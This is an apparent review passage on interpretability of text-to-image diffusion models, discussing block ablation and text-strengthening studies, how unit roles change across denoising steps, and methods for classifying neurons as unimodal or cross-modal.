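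*Revelio* and the SDXL Turbo study find the same general order, with layout first and texture late, but they differ on where in the network each is handled. Their block names refer to different places in different U-Nets, and SDXL Turbo's detail and texture blocks belong to the same stage. *Revelio* also uses a different kind of evidence. It shows that information about grass can be read from a layer, but the layer may have received that information from a skip connection and may contribute little to generating the grass.

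The researchers ran the same analysis on DiT, a diffusion transformer. Of the five blocks tested, block 14, in the middle, had the purest features for breeds, and its classifier accuracy of 88.61% equalled that of up_ft1. But they found no features that grouped animals by position, and DiT's activations had no clearly localised regions like Stable Diffusion's. The grid in a U-Net shrinks and grows, which may push layout into the coarse layers. A transformer keeps the same number of tokens throughout, so its early blocks may not do what the U-Net's bottleneck does.

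### Removing blocks and changing their text

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TexTailor*, tested this kind of division in three large MM-DiTs: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with 38 blocks, FLUX.1-Dev with 57, and Qwen-Image with 60. They wrote 633 prompts about colour, shape and spatial relations. For each prompt and each of five seeds, they edited one block at a time in three ways:

1. They removed the block.
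2. They disabled its text input by replacing the text tokens' hidden states with zeros.
3. They strengthened its text input by doubling those hidden states.

They used a vision-language model to check whether the picture matched the prompt, and measured how similar it was to the unedited one.

Removing one of the first few blocks or one of the last did considerable damage, but most middle blocks could be removed with little harm. In a separate speed test on FLUX, the team removed blocks 30, 40 and 50 and skipped guidance in a third of the steps. Combined with an existing speed-up method, these changes lowered a human-preference score only from 29.05 to 28.86. However, removing block 18 of FLUX, in the middle, or block 35 of Stable Diffusion 3.5, near the end, did much more damage than removing their neighbours. Surkov and colleagues had also singled out layer 18 in a faster version of FLUX,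 because its activations were unusually large and removing or patching it had a strong effect. In *TexTailor*, Li and colleagues suggest that this layer may mark the border between the blocks with separate text and image streams and those with a single stream. It may therefore matter for a structural reason rather than because it carries a particular kind of content.

Disabling a block's text input usually did more harm than removing the block. The harm was greatest in roughly the first 20 blocks, while disabling the text input in late blocks hardly changed the CLIP score. Li and colleagues conclude that early blocks set the picture's meaning and late blocks refine its details.

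The edit itself could produce part of that pattern. Removing a block deletes one update, but setting the running text representation to zero deletes everything the text stream has built up. If later blocks inherit the zeros, disabling the text at block 5 of Stable Diffusion 3.5 affects more than 30 blocks, while disabling it at block 35 affects only the last few. Early edits would then do more damage even if every block used the text equally. Separating the two explanations would require restoring the original text representation for the next block.

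Where a block normalises the text before using it, doubling the text mainly changes what the block passes on. Layer normalisation removes the overall size of a vector, so LN(2c) = LN(c), and the text is no stronger inside the block. Suppose the running text representation has the value 4 in some direction and the block adds 2. The block's update normally makes up a third of the result (2 out of 6), but after doubling it makes up a fifth (2 out of 10). The text stream then keeps more of what it already held, which might explain why the edit can help the model follow the prompt.

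### What strengthening the text can show

In the doubling test, a broad range of blocks improved the match with the prompt, and Li and colleagues chose four or five of them per model. For their main tests, they multiplied the text in these blocks by 1.5. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the colour score rose from 0.728 to 0.805, shape from 0.559 to 0.674, and texture from 0.747 to 0.843. The overall GenEval score rose from 66.42% to 71.63%, mostly because objects appeared in the requested position more often (39.25%, up from 23.25%). In Qwen-Image, which started with higher scores, colour and texture improved by only about 0.01 and shape did not improve.

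These gains are in how well the picture matches the prompt, and image quality didn't always improve with them. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the human-preference score fell slightly, from 29.29 to 28.95, and an automatic aesthetic score fell from 6.10 to 5.94. In FLUX, both scores rose slightly.

Li and colleagues ran several controls on FLUX:

| Text edit in FLUX | Colour | Shape | Spatial relations |
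|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.491 | 0.294 |
| Five selected blocks, × 1.5 | 0.780 | 0.548 | 0.328 |
| Five random blocks | 0.762 | 0.507 | 0.312 |
| All blocks | 0.236 | 0.274 | 0.050 |
| Selected blocks, × 0.9 | 0.689 | 0.440 | 0.261 |
| Selected blocks, × 0.7 | 0.316 | 0.265 | 0.110 |

The selected blocks did better than the random ones on every measure, but the random blocks still provided 63% of the gain for colour, 53% for spatial relations and 29% for shape. The choice of blocks therefore matters most for shape, while much of the improvement in colour comes from strengthening the text in almost any blocks. Strengthening it in every block badly damaged the results, as did weakening it to 0.7 in only five blocks.

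Colour, shape and spatial relations also responded similarly to the single-block edits. Li and colleagues see this as an advantage, because one set of blocks works for all three. The study therefore found a range of blocks in which the text strongly influences whatever the prompt describes, rather than separate blocks for colour and shape. Texture also improved, although it was not used to select the blocks. These results show no counterpart to SDXL Turbo's apparent split between a detail block and a texture block, but the SDXL Turbo study used individual features, which could reveal differences that edits to whole blocks would miss.

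### Is it really coarse to fine?

*Revelio* and *TexTailor* both describe the level of detail changing with depth. When each layer's activations are used for a visual task, performance is well known to rise with depth and then fall, which seems to support this. The common explanation is that the signal goes from coarse to fine through the network, and that performance peaks where the level of detail suits the task.

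Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong*, propose a different explanation. The network's job is to predict a target, which may be the noise ε, the clean latent x₀ or a mixture such as u = ε − x₀. They argue that a representation of what the picture shows forms along the way, as a by-product. They divide the network into three phases:

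1. In the *preparation phase*, early layers extract information about the noise and the clean latent and store it for later.
2. In the *rising phase*, an abstract representation of the picture's content forms.
3. In the *descent phase*, the network combines this representation with the stored information to write the prediction.

The network has to keep information about the latent's exact values until the end. For example, if one number in the latent has a clean value of 0.4 and the noise is 1.0, the target u is 0.6. Knowing that this position belongs to a dog's ear is not enough to recover that target.

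To test the idea, Meng and colleagues set the outputs of the feed-forward layers in the preparation phase to zero, then measured the prediction loss and the result of a semantic probe. The probe, which involves no training, compares activations to match a point in one photograph to a point in another photograph of a similar object, such as a second cat.

| Outputs set to zero | Prediction loss | Matching between photographs |
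|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3852 | – |
| Feed-forward layers, preparation phase | 0.4176 | Better |
| The same number of layers, rising phase | 0.4255 | Worse |

Zeroing the attention outputs in the preparation phase barely raised the loss, to 0.3863. So the early feed-forward layers help the model to predict its target, but their output interferes with matching one cat's ear to another's. This is unexpected under the coarse-to-fine account, because if these layers provided a rough first sketch of the content, removing them should have made matching harder.

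Meng and colleagues explain the descent phase by proposing that the content remains but other signals mask it. For example, two matching points might have the activations (1, 3) and (1, −3), where the first number represents content and the second the prediction. Their cosine similarity is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they would look very different under the probe. If a linear layer removed the second number, they would match perfectly. When Meng and colleagues added a trainable linear layer to the probe, matching improved throughout the network, most of all in the descent phase. They accept that the level of detail may also change, so the result weakens the coarse-to-fine account without ruling it out.

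The new account also predicts that training on a mixed target requires more preparation than training on a pure one, because the network needs to keep information about both the noise and the clean latent. The models showed this pattern, but a more direct test gave mixed results. Meng and colleagues replaced either the noise part or the clean part of the early feed-forward outputs with random values, expecting more damage when they replaced the part the model needed. In many cases the two replacements did almost equal damage. In a model that predicts noise, for instance, the average loss rose from 0.396 to 0.619 with one replacement and 0.628 with the other.

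Meng and colleagues trained their own transformers, based on the DiT and SiT designs, on ImageNet, which has class labels instead of captions. None of these models took text prompts, so the study can't show how an MM-DiT divides work between text and image. The three phases it describes may not have the same boundaries in an MM-DiT, or exist in the same form. Meng and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their models and larger ones such as FLUX and Qwen-Image.

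Even so, it offers another possible explanation for some of the results in *TexTailor*. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 predict a mixture of noise and clean latent, the kind of target that needed the longest preparation in Meng and colleagues' models. Removing an early block could damage the picture because the model loses information about the noise, rather than because the block holds the subject. Removing a late block could damage fine detail because that block writes the prediction, whatever its content. A benchmark would show much the same drop in quality after either edit.

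### A few extreme channels

In diffusion transformers, a few channels may have values far larger than all the others. These *massive activations* can also distort this kind of probe. Suppose two positions have the activations (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.9999, although they have only the first channel in common. Without that channel, the similarity is 0. Gan, Tu and colleagues (2025) adjust massive activations to make diffusion transformers better at matching points between images. Meng and colleagues cite this work as an example of normalising activations after the fact.

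Better matching doesn't show what these channels contribute to the image. Ablating them could, but setting a channel to 0 when its value is almost always near 100 would be a drastic change. Mean ablation, which replaces the value with its average, would be a fairer test, provided the researcher scores the subject and the surface detail separately.

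## Does a unit do the same thing at every denoising step?

Most of the edits described so far change a unit in the same way at every denoising step. ConceptPrune scores weights at each early step but then pools the selections into one permanent deletion. NeurErase is unusual in applying its edits only at the early steps. The network's task changes as the noise falls. At the first step, it has to predict a scene from a latent that is almost pure noise and barely shows it. The scene is settled by the last steps, which mostly clean up surfaces and edges.

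### One set of weights, many tasks

The training loss averages a separate error for each noise level, so the levels affect each other only through the weights they share. Tsui, Gu and Liu (2026), in *Noise-Level Adjacency in Diffusion Training*, tested how much this sharing helps on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. A single network with 14 million parameters reached an FID of 4.68. Four narrower networks with the same total number of parameters reached 7.11 when each handled a continuous quarter of the noise levels, and 9.59 when each took every fourth level. Four networks with continuous ranges, each as wide as the single network, reached 4.65. Removing all sharing between the ranges did not worsen FID when the networks were equally wide, so a feature learned for one noise level probably helps mainly at neighbouring levels.

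Older work also suggests this. In *Efficient Diffusion Training via Min-SNR Weighting Strategy* (2023), fine-tuning a model on one group of steps improved its predictions at neighbouring steps and often harmed them at distant ones. According to *Addressing Negative Transfer in Diffusion Models* (2023), the gradients for two noise levels are less aligned the further apart the levels are. These results make it plausible that many weights are compromises between different tasks, but they concern whole networks and don't show that any particular neuron changes its role.

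A neuron computes the same function of its input at every step, so any change in its role must come from its input or from what later layers do with its output. In the diffusion transformer layers analysed in *DifFRACT* (2026), the current step affects the feed-forward layer only through the layer's ordinary input, whose distribution shifts during denoising. The researchers trained small sparse networks, called transcoders, to predict the layer's output from its input. For the text stream, transcoders without the step as an extra input had twice the error of those with it, or needed several times as many active features.

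This makes a single scaling factor hard to interpret. Suppose a neuron has the value 8 at an early step, where it affects layout, 2 at a middle step, where it affects style, and 0.5 at a late step, where it affects fur. Halving its value at every step subtracts 4, 1 and 0.25. The early change is the largest, and it also alters the latent that the later steps receive. If the fur looks wrong in the final picture, the late edit may have caused it directly, or the early edit may have caused it by putting the dog in a different pose.

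### Features at three points in generation

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, studied the steps separately in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated images from 200,000 prompts in 50 denoising steps, and recorded the vectors that three cross-attention blocks add to the running representation at the first, middle and last steps. The blocks are the U-Net's bottleneck and its nearest neighbour on each side. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder with 5,120 features for each combination of block, step and guidance run, and allowed at most 10 or 20 features to be active at any image position.

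The features capture only part of what the blocks do. In the prompted run, the bottleneck autoencoders with 20 active features explained 63.3% of the variance at the first step and about 57% at the other two.

To label the features, Tinaz and colleagues generated images from another 40,000 prompts, then used automatic tagging, detection and segmentation to find the objects in them. They gave a feature an object's name if its active area overlapped the object's mask with an IoU above 0.5. They therefore labelled even features from the first step, when the latent is still noise, according to where objects appeared in the finished images.

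They used these labels to predict the layout of 5,000 new images:

1. Find the most active features at each image position.
2. Turn the names attached to those features into word vectors, and average them.
3. Compare the average with the word vector of a noun from the prompt, such as "church".
4. Mark the positions where the similarity exceeds a threshold, and compare them with the church in the finished picture.

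At the first step, features from the bottleneck gave an average IoU of about 0.26, when the model's prediction of the clean image showed no recognisable scene. Accuracy rose up to the middle step and then levelled off. The predicted masks also became more detailed. The last mask for one church left out its doors and windows, presumably because more specific features had come to represent them.

A score of 0.26 is hard to judge without a baseline, since a mask covering the whole picture would get the same score for any object that fills 26% of it. The example masks are more convincing, with several men and some palm trees in roughly the right places. Features from the unprompted run also predicted the layout at the first step, though less accurately, so the starting noise probably fixes part of the layout. This makes sense for prompts that don't specify where things should go.

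Tinaz and colleagues edited the bottleneck in two ways to test whether the features affect the picture, which prediction alone doesn't show. To move an object, they added the directions of its features in one quadrant of the image and subtracted them elsewhere. To change the style, they added one feature's direction at every position. They made these edits during the first 40% of the process, the next 40% or the last 20%.

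The layout test covered ten objects and four quadrants, and a segmentation model located each object's centre. The style test used 1,000 prompts, with features for cartoons, paintings, and sea and sand. An edit counted as a success if the image's CLIP similarity to the feature's labels rose by any amount.

| Stage edited | Object in the chosen quadrant | Style edit succeeded | Average rise in CLIP similarity | Overall change from the style edit (LPIPS) |
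|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Early edits placed objects in the chosen quadrant clearly more often than the 25% expected by chance. In the middle stage, the same kind of edit mostly distorted the picture or changed what was already in the quadrant. In one case, an edit meant to move a large book turned a teacup into a book. Late edits altered only small local details.

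Style edits worked best in the middle stage, where they gave pictures a cartoon look or a sandy texture and left the objects in place. In the early stage, adding a style feature rearranged the scene without giving it the style. In the last stage, adding one changed only minor texture, even at high strength. The success rates understate these differences, because an edit with no consistent effect on style would still raise the similarity in about half of the images.

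However, the strength setting for moving objects was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the last. Some of the early stage's advantage may therefore come from its higher setting, although the distortions in the middle stage suggest that a higher setting there would have ruined the picture. The stages also differed in length, with the last covering half as much of the process as each of the others.

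The style edits had similar strengths (8, 10 and 10), but their features may not match across steps. Tinaz and colleagues chose the style features at the middle step, then looked for counterparts in the separately trained autoencoders by comparing labels. Those labels are object names, which describe a cartoon style poorly. The early edits may have failed because the model has no cartoon feature at that stage, or because the matching picked the wrong feature.

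A dictionary that covers every step avoids the matching. In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) trained one autoencoder on all 50 steps of SDXL, using the same four blocks that Surkov and colleagues studied in SDXL Turbo. As denoising proceeded, activity related to a concept moved from the earliest of these blocks, down.2.1, towards the later ones. When Lei and Yao shifted the range of steps used to choose a concept's top ten features, the old and new sets had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.735. Changing the random seed gave a lower similarity of 0.525. So the features that represent a concept seem fairly stable across steps, while the block where they are active changes. But the training loss rewards similar use of the dictionary across blocks, which may account for some of the stability. A block's activity also doesn't measure its effect on the picture.

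### Answering questions about an unfinished picture

Object labels give little information about lighting, fur or the number of apples. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, covered a wider range of image properties by training a language model, which they call a Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle, to answer questions about the final image from activations partway through generation. The activations come from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an MM-DiT, and the language model is the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

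A small convolutional network condenses the 1,024 image tokens of one block into 64 vectors, which replace 64 placeholder words in front of the question. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a separate oracle for each of steps 6, 13 and 21 out of 28, using about 2.5 million question-answer pairs from 500,000 images. Some questions are about details in the prompt, and others are about details it leaves open, such as the colour of the letter when the prompt is just "capital letter a".

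They tested the oracles on 1,000 new images, with 3,000 questions of each kind. For comparison, they gave the oracle no activations, or activations from another image. They also had a vision-language model answer from the picture decoded at the same step. The results for step 6 were:

| Basis for the answer | Correct, details in the prompt | Correct, details left open |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 12.20% | 35.87% |
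| Question and another image's activations | 22.20% | 37.53% |
| Question and the picture decoded at step 6 | 23.97% | 43.50% |
| Question and the right activations | 55.30% | 66.60% |

The oracle gets over a third of the open details right without any activations, so the figure of 66.60% overstates how much it extracts from them. The fairest comparison is with shuffled activations, where the gain is 29 points for open details and 33 for details in the prompt.

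A language model given the full prompt did worse than the oracle on the open details at every step tested, so the oracle wasn't simply recovering the prompt and guessing the rest. The scores in the table come from an AI judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which agreed with the study's main judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, on more than 90% of the oracle's answers. The team did not check either judge against human ratings.

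At later steps, accuracy stayed roughly level for details in the prompt and tended to rise for details not in the prompt. After step 6, accuracy improved little for lighting, viewpoint, and the placement and presence of objects, but much more for texture, the exact identity of objects, clothing, hair and colour. It rose sharply between steps 6 and 13 for materials and colours, and between steps 13 and 21 for the number of objects.

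A small improvement doesn't prove that the model settles a property early. Many questions about presence have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing alone gives a high starting score. Measuring the oracle's accuracy without activations, separately for each category, would show how much this matters. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that low accuracy at step 6 is also ambiguous, because the activations may lack the information or the oracle may be unable to extract it.

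They also tested each oracle at steps it had not seen in training. Accuracy was generally highest at or near the training step and fell with distance from it. So at distant steps, the same coordinates hold the information in a form that the oracle decodes less accurately. This is a problem for any method that gives a neuron one meaning, or one scaling factor, for the whole denoising process.

### Ranking components for a named attribute

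The oracle can also help find the components behind an attribute. Yamamoto and colleagues considered 1,375 components in the image stream of the first 21 blocks. These are the feed-forward layers, the attention biases and the attention heads, with the joint-attention heads split by whether they bring in information from image or text tokens. Activation patching would need a separate run for each component, whereas *attribution patching* estimates all the effects from gradients, using the same kind of first-order approximation as Cones.

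For door colour, they generated two pictures from the same noise, with prompts that differed only in "red door" and "blue door". They then measured how strongly the oracle preferred one answer to the other:

$$M = \log p(\text{red}) - \log p(\text{blue})$$

If a component's output is w_red in one run and w_blue in the other, its score is

$$S = (w_{\text{red}} - w_{\text{blue}})\cdot \bar{g},$$

where ḡ is a weighted average of the gradient of M with respect to that output, taken at 32 points between the two runs' inputs. For example, let the outputs be (3, 1) and (1, 2), and let the average gradient be (0.5, 0.2). The score is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. If M differs by 4 between the two pictures, the component accounts for an estimated fifth of the difference. Averaging matters because the oracle's answer may barely respond to small changes near either picture but flip somewhere in between,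 and a gradient at one end would miss the flip.

These scores estimate what changes the *oracle's answer*, so the team tested them on pictures. They ran the red-door prompt but replaced the outputs of the top-ranked components with those from the blue-door run, at all 28 steps and in both guidance runs. GPT-5.6 Luna then judged the door's colour. In a separate check, it compared the result with the two intact pictures and rated it as fine, degraded or broken. A broken picture, with no recognisable object or scene, counted as a failure regardless of the colour judgement.

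This check rules out ruined images, but a degraded picture, with ghosting or a grid pattern over a recognisable scene, could still count as a success. The results therefore don't measure unintended damage to the image.

The table gives the average success rates for five attributes, with 16 pairs of prompts for each:

| How the components were chosen | 4 swapped | 8 swapped | 16 swapped | 32 swapped |
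|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, from the same kinds of component | 7.5% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 12.5% |
| Attribution through a vision-language model reading the step-6 picture | 32.5% | 38.8% | 58.8% | 60.0% |
| Attribution through the oracle | 56.2% | 65.0% | 81.2% | 86.3% |

Swapping 32 components, about 2% of those scored, was usually enough to change the attribute. With that many swapped, the oracle succeeded for 87.5% of the style pairs and the vision-language model for 12.5%, but their success rates were equal for door colour.

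Feed-forward layers in the early blocks, especially the first (block 0), scored highly for every attribute at all three steps. Other components depended more on the attribute:

- For door colour, block 14 had the largest share of the total score at every step tested.
- For artistic style and colour saturation, block 14 also contributed throughout, but block 0 had overtaken it by step 21.
- For the main subject and for whether it was wet or dry, these two blocks had a smaller combined share, so more of the score came from elsewhere.

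Attention heads contributed less through text tokens at later steps, while the four highest-scoring components accounted for a growing share of the total. At this coarse level, a component's estimated importance for one attribute changes during denoising.

Block 0 may not determine the colour of a door, despite its high scores. It processes the latent from the previous step almost directly, so its output in the blue-door run contains information about the blue-door picture. Swapping in that output at every step may just transfer this information to the other run.

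Yamamoto and colleagues therefore tested specificity further by training small adapters on only eight components to change the oracle's answer. Adapters on the top components for the intended attribute produced it in 34.4% of images, compared with 16.9% for the top "main subject" components and 8.1% for random ones. The gap between the first two was wider for turning photographs into oil paintings (59.5% against 27.5%) than for turning red doors blue (33.0% against 24.5%). So the rankings are partly specific to the attribute, but components chosen for something else still have a considerable effect.

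### Readable, used and editable

Suppose a prompt asks for a dog without describing its coat, and the finished picture shows curly fur. One could make three different claims about the fur at step 6:

- *The texture is readable.* An oracle answers "curly" from the activations at that step. It may be right because the activations already specify curls. It may also be right because they specify a poodle, and the language model has learned that poodles are curly.
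- *The texture is used.* The rest of the computation depends on that information at that step. To test this, one would remove it at step 6 only and see whether the fur comes out straight. If the network works out the coat again from the breed at step 13, the fur will stay curly, even though its texture was readable at step 6.
- *The texture is editable.* Pushing the activations towards "curly" at that step changes the fur. A strong enough push might put curls on a smooth-haired dog through a block that normally has nothing to do with fur.

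Information can also be in use before anyone can read it, if the oracle is too weak to extract it.

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, how accurately layout can be read from the model's features at a given step is a poor guide to whether editing those features will change it. Tinaz and colleagues' predicted masks were least accurate at the first step, yet early edits moved objects successfully 80% of the time. The masks were much better at the last step, so the model still represented the layout, but late edits to those features did no better than chance.

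The evidence is less clear for colour. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Görgün, Sammani and colleagues (2025) changed the prompt partway through generation, for example from "a realistic photo of a person" to "a realistic photo of an old person", and checked whether the new concept appeared. In five models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, they had to add colour, style, weather and time of day early, but could add age and gender as late as around the middle, and accessories often later still. Yet Yamamoto and colleagues' oracle reads colour, among other properties, much better after step 6.

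The network might fix a colour before the oracle can read it. But the two studies also cover different cases, because the oracle's questions concern colours that the prompt leaves open, while Görgün and colleagues put the colour in the prompt. Their new prompt also stays in place for all the remaining steps, so their experiment finds the latest step at which adding a concept still works, not the step at which the network uses it.

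The oracle's answers do contain information related to what the model draws. Yamamoto and colleagues trained adapters on the image generator to make the oracle's answers at step 6 match a target, such as "a pencil sketch". With a tight limit on the average change to the images, the target appeared in 40.6% of them, compared with 16.4% for adapters trained through a vision-language model. But the adapters were active at all 28 steps during generation, as were the component swaps, so neither result shows that the model uses the information at step 6. Testing that would require mean-ablating a component at step 6 alone.

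## How are unimodal and cross-modal units told apart?

If a unit's activation reveals that a dog will have curly fur, the information could have come from the word "poodle" in the prompt, from the half-finished picture, or from both. A unit is *unimodal* if it depends on only one of these sources, and *cross-modal* if it depends on both or carries information from one to the other. Researchers use three criteria to decide which it is:

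- *Wiring*: which inputs can reach the unit, given the layer or stream that contains it.
- *Response*: which inputs actually change its activation.
- *Effect*: what changes in the picture when someone edits it.

Classifying a neuron by its wiring, its response, or the effect of removing it can give different results. For example, a neuron in the text stream of an MM-DiT might become more active when the unfinished picture contains a dog, and removing it might leave the dog in place but make its fur smooth. Its wiring suggests text and its response suggests the image, while its effect is on texture, which is not a modality.

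The effect criterion is hard to apply to image generators because they only produce images, so every effect is visual. The closest thing to a textual effect is an image that still looks plausible but no longer matches the prompt.

### What the wiring settles

The network's architecture determines which inputs can reach a unit, so identifying them requires no experiment. In Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x, the keys and values of cross-attention take only the encoded prompt as input, so those neurons are certainly text units. Layers before the first cross-attention layer receive no text directly. Later layers, including convolutions and self-attention, can depend on both text and image because cross-attention has already added information from the prompt to the image features.

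Even the earliest image layers are free of text influence only at the first denoising step. After that, the latent depends partly on the prompt, so a channel in the first convolution could distinguish "dog" from "cat" by responding to the faint dog formed in earlier steps.

An MM-DiT mixes the two sources sooner. The prompt's summary vector reaches the image stream in the first block, and the first joint attention operation gives the text stream access to the image. Going strictly by the wiring, nearly every unit in such a model is cross-modal. The distinction is therefore useful only with some measure of how much each source affects a unit, which response-based methods try to provide.

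### Sorting neurons by where they are active

Most of these methods come from vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and write an answer. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, sorted the 352,256 hidden feed-forward neurons of one such model, LLaVA 1.5. They ran it on 23,000 pictures with detailed descriptions and kept the 50 picture-text pairs that activated each neuron most. They then applied two thresholds to each pair:

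- The neuron is active on the picture if its activation exceeds 2 on more than four image tokens.
- The neuron is active on the text if its activation exceeds 3 on more than two text tokens.

A pair counts as visual or textual if it passes only one test, depending on which test it passes, as multimodal if it passes both, and as unknown if it passes neither. The neuron's probability of belonging to each class is the share of its pairs of that type. If 30 of the 50 pairs are visual, 15 multimodal and 5 unknown, the probabilities are 0.6 for visual, 0.3 for multimodal and 0.1 for unknown.

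Many neurons clearly favoured one kind of token. Others were active on both, usually for the same concept, for example on image patches showing doughnuts and on the word "doughnuts". The rule records where a neuron is active but doesn't show what that activity depends on. Attention carries information from the picture to the text tokens, so a neuron active on the word "doughnuts" may be reacting to the doughnuts in the picture. Testing this would require changing the picture while keeping the text the same.

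### Changing the input instead

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, did vary the input. They asked vision-language models about the same fact in three ways: with text alone, with a picture and a question that didn't name the subject ("the person in the image"), and with a picture and a question that did. They scored each feed-forward neuron by how strongly it pushed the model towards the target word:

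$$s_i = o_i\,(w_t \cdot v_i)$$

Here o_i is the neuron's activation at the last token, v_i contains its outgoing weights, and w_t is the vector the model uses to score the word t. A neuron with an activation of 3 and a product w_t · v_i of 0.4 contributes 1.2 to the score for t. The set for each way of asking consists of the 50, 100 or 1,000 highest-scoring neurons.

In InstructBLIP, the text set and the picture set had an overlap of 0.018 for the top 50 neurons and 0.022 for the top 1,000. If the model has about as many neurons as LLaVA, two random sets of 1,000 would share about three, so the overlap for the top 1,000 is small but above chance. The picture set and the combined set had an overlap of about 0.93.

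Fu and colleagues conclude that the model keeps separate pathways for the same knowledge. Their editing tests support this, because existing methods that changed a fact for questions with a picture often left the old answer unchanged for text-only questions. But the questions in the picture set also contain text, so the set does not isolate images. The overlap of 0.93 may just mean that naming the subject makes little difference once the model has a picture of it. The layers containing the top neurons also varied between models. In InstructBLIP, the top neurons moved to shallower layers when there was a picture, whereas in LLaVA and Qwen-VL they stayed mostly in deep layers.

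A neuron's high contribution score for a concept does not show that editing the neuron will remove only that concept. *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2023) reports that the top ten neurons for a concept in LLaVA had an average score of 2.333 for that concept and 0.014 for random ones. But when the researchers perturbed the top five neurons for "tree", LLaVA stopped describing a tree against a blue sky and wrote repetitive nonsense about "Hamon's Garden". The edit removed the word "tree" along with the rest of the description.

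A more convincing test computes an edit from one modality and applies it in the other. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) applies this test to models that take recordings as input. The researchers computed the difference between the activations for two labels from text alone and added it to supposedly cross-modal neurons while the model processed a recording. In 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and label, this increased the target answer significantly more than the same edit did in any of five random sets of equal size. Neurons no better than random ones would come first among the six sets in only about 12 combinations, even if the difference didn't have to be significant. In an image generator, one could similarly compute a direction from prompts and add it to neurons at image positions while the prompt stays neutral.

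### A modality score for CLIP

CLIP's two encoders give a picture and its caption vectors with the same number of coordinates. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, assign each coordinate d a modality dominance score based on M picture-caption pairs. Let a_i be the size of the coordinate's value for picture i, ignoring its sign, and b_i the size of its value for the matching caption. The score is the picture's average share of the two:

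$$R(d) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}\frac{a_i}{a_i + b_i}$$

If a coordinate has the value 0.6 for a picture and 0.2 for its caption, that pair contributes 0.75. A coordinate is text-dominant if its score R(d) is more than one standard deviation below the mean over all coordinates, image-dominant if it is more than one standard deviation above, and cross-modal in between. Because these cut-offs are relative, the least skewed coordinates would still count as text-dominant in a version of CLIP where every coordinate had larger values for pictures than for captions.

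The score also measures how large a coordinate's values are, not how much information they carry. A coordinate that is always 3 for pictures and always 1 for captions scores 0.75, although it can't distinguish one picture from another.

Yan and colleagues checked the classes by setting their coordinates to zero and using the remaining ones to classify pictures or texts:

| Coordinates set to zero | Accuracy, pictures | Accuracy, texts |
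|---|---|---|
| None | 0.776 | 0.713 |
| 426 image-dominant | 0.750 | 0.702 |
| 426 random | 0.757 | 0.694 |
| 554 text-dominant | 0.760 | 0.683 |
| 554 random | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| 44 cross-modal | 0.769 | 0.712 |
| 44 random | 0.773 | 0.710 |

Removing image-dominant coordinates lowered accuracy more than random removal did for pictures and less for texts, and removing text-dominant ones did the opposite. All four differences are in the predicted direction, but they are at most one percentage point. Yan and colleagues report relative standard deviations of up to 3% between runs, which is about two points at these accuracies, so some of the differences could be noise.

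The class sizes are also odd. The table has only 44 cross-modal coordinates out of 1,024, although Yan and colleagues call this class the majority. With cut-offs one standard deviation from the mean, a bell-shaped distribution would make about two-thirds of the coordinates cross-modal.

### Why the tests don't carry over to a generator

An image generator can't run on text alone or on an image alone. It always processes a latent, and even a latent of pure noise influences the layout of the finished picture. An empty prompt is still a text input.

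*Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (2024) explains that the text encoder puts a "begin" token before the prompt's words and an "end" token and padding after them. These tokens are present even when the prompt is empty. Later tokens can't affect the encoding of earlier ones, so the "begin" token has the same encoding for every prompt. For ordinary prompts (those that don't make the model reproduce a memorised training picture), it receives more than 80% of the attention at every denoising step. Emptying the prompt therefore leaves the main target of cross-attention unchanged, and a neuron that depends heavily on this constant signal would look independent of text.

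Replacing all text vectors with zeros would remove the constant, but the network never received such an input in training. Any change in a neuron's activation could be a reaction to the abnormal input.

An alternative is to vary both the prompt and the noise and measure how much of a unit's variation comes from each. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) is a precedent for this design, though it studies attention maps and doesn't sort units. It ran every prompt in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the same 16 noise seeds to compare words under identical noise.

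The following illustration uses invented numbers. Take the prompts "a dog in a forest" (D) and "a cat in a forest" (C), and two noise seeds. Record a unit's activation a at the first denoising step, averaged over image positions, in all four combinations. Then compute

$$p = \tfrac{1}{4}(a_{D1} + a_{D2} - a_{C1} - a_{C2})$$

$$s = \tfrac{1}{4}(a_{D1} - a_{D2} + a_{C1} - a_{C2})$$

$$i = \tfrac{1}{4}(a_{D1} - a_{D2} - a_{C1} + a_{C2})$$

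for the prompt, the seed and their interaction. The variance of the four values is exactly p² + s² + i², so each term divided by this sum gives a share of the variation.

| Invented unit | D, seed 1 | D, seed 2 | C, seed 1 | C, seed 2 | Prompt | Seed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| C | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
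| D | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| E | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

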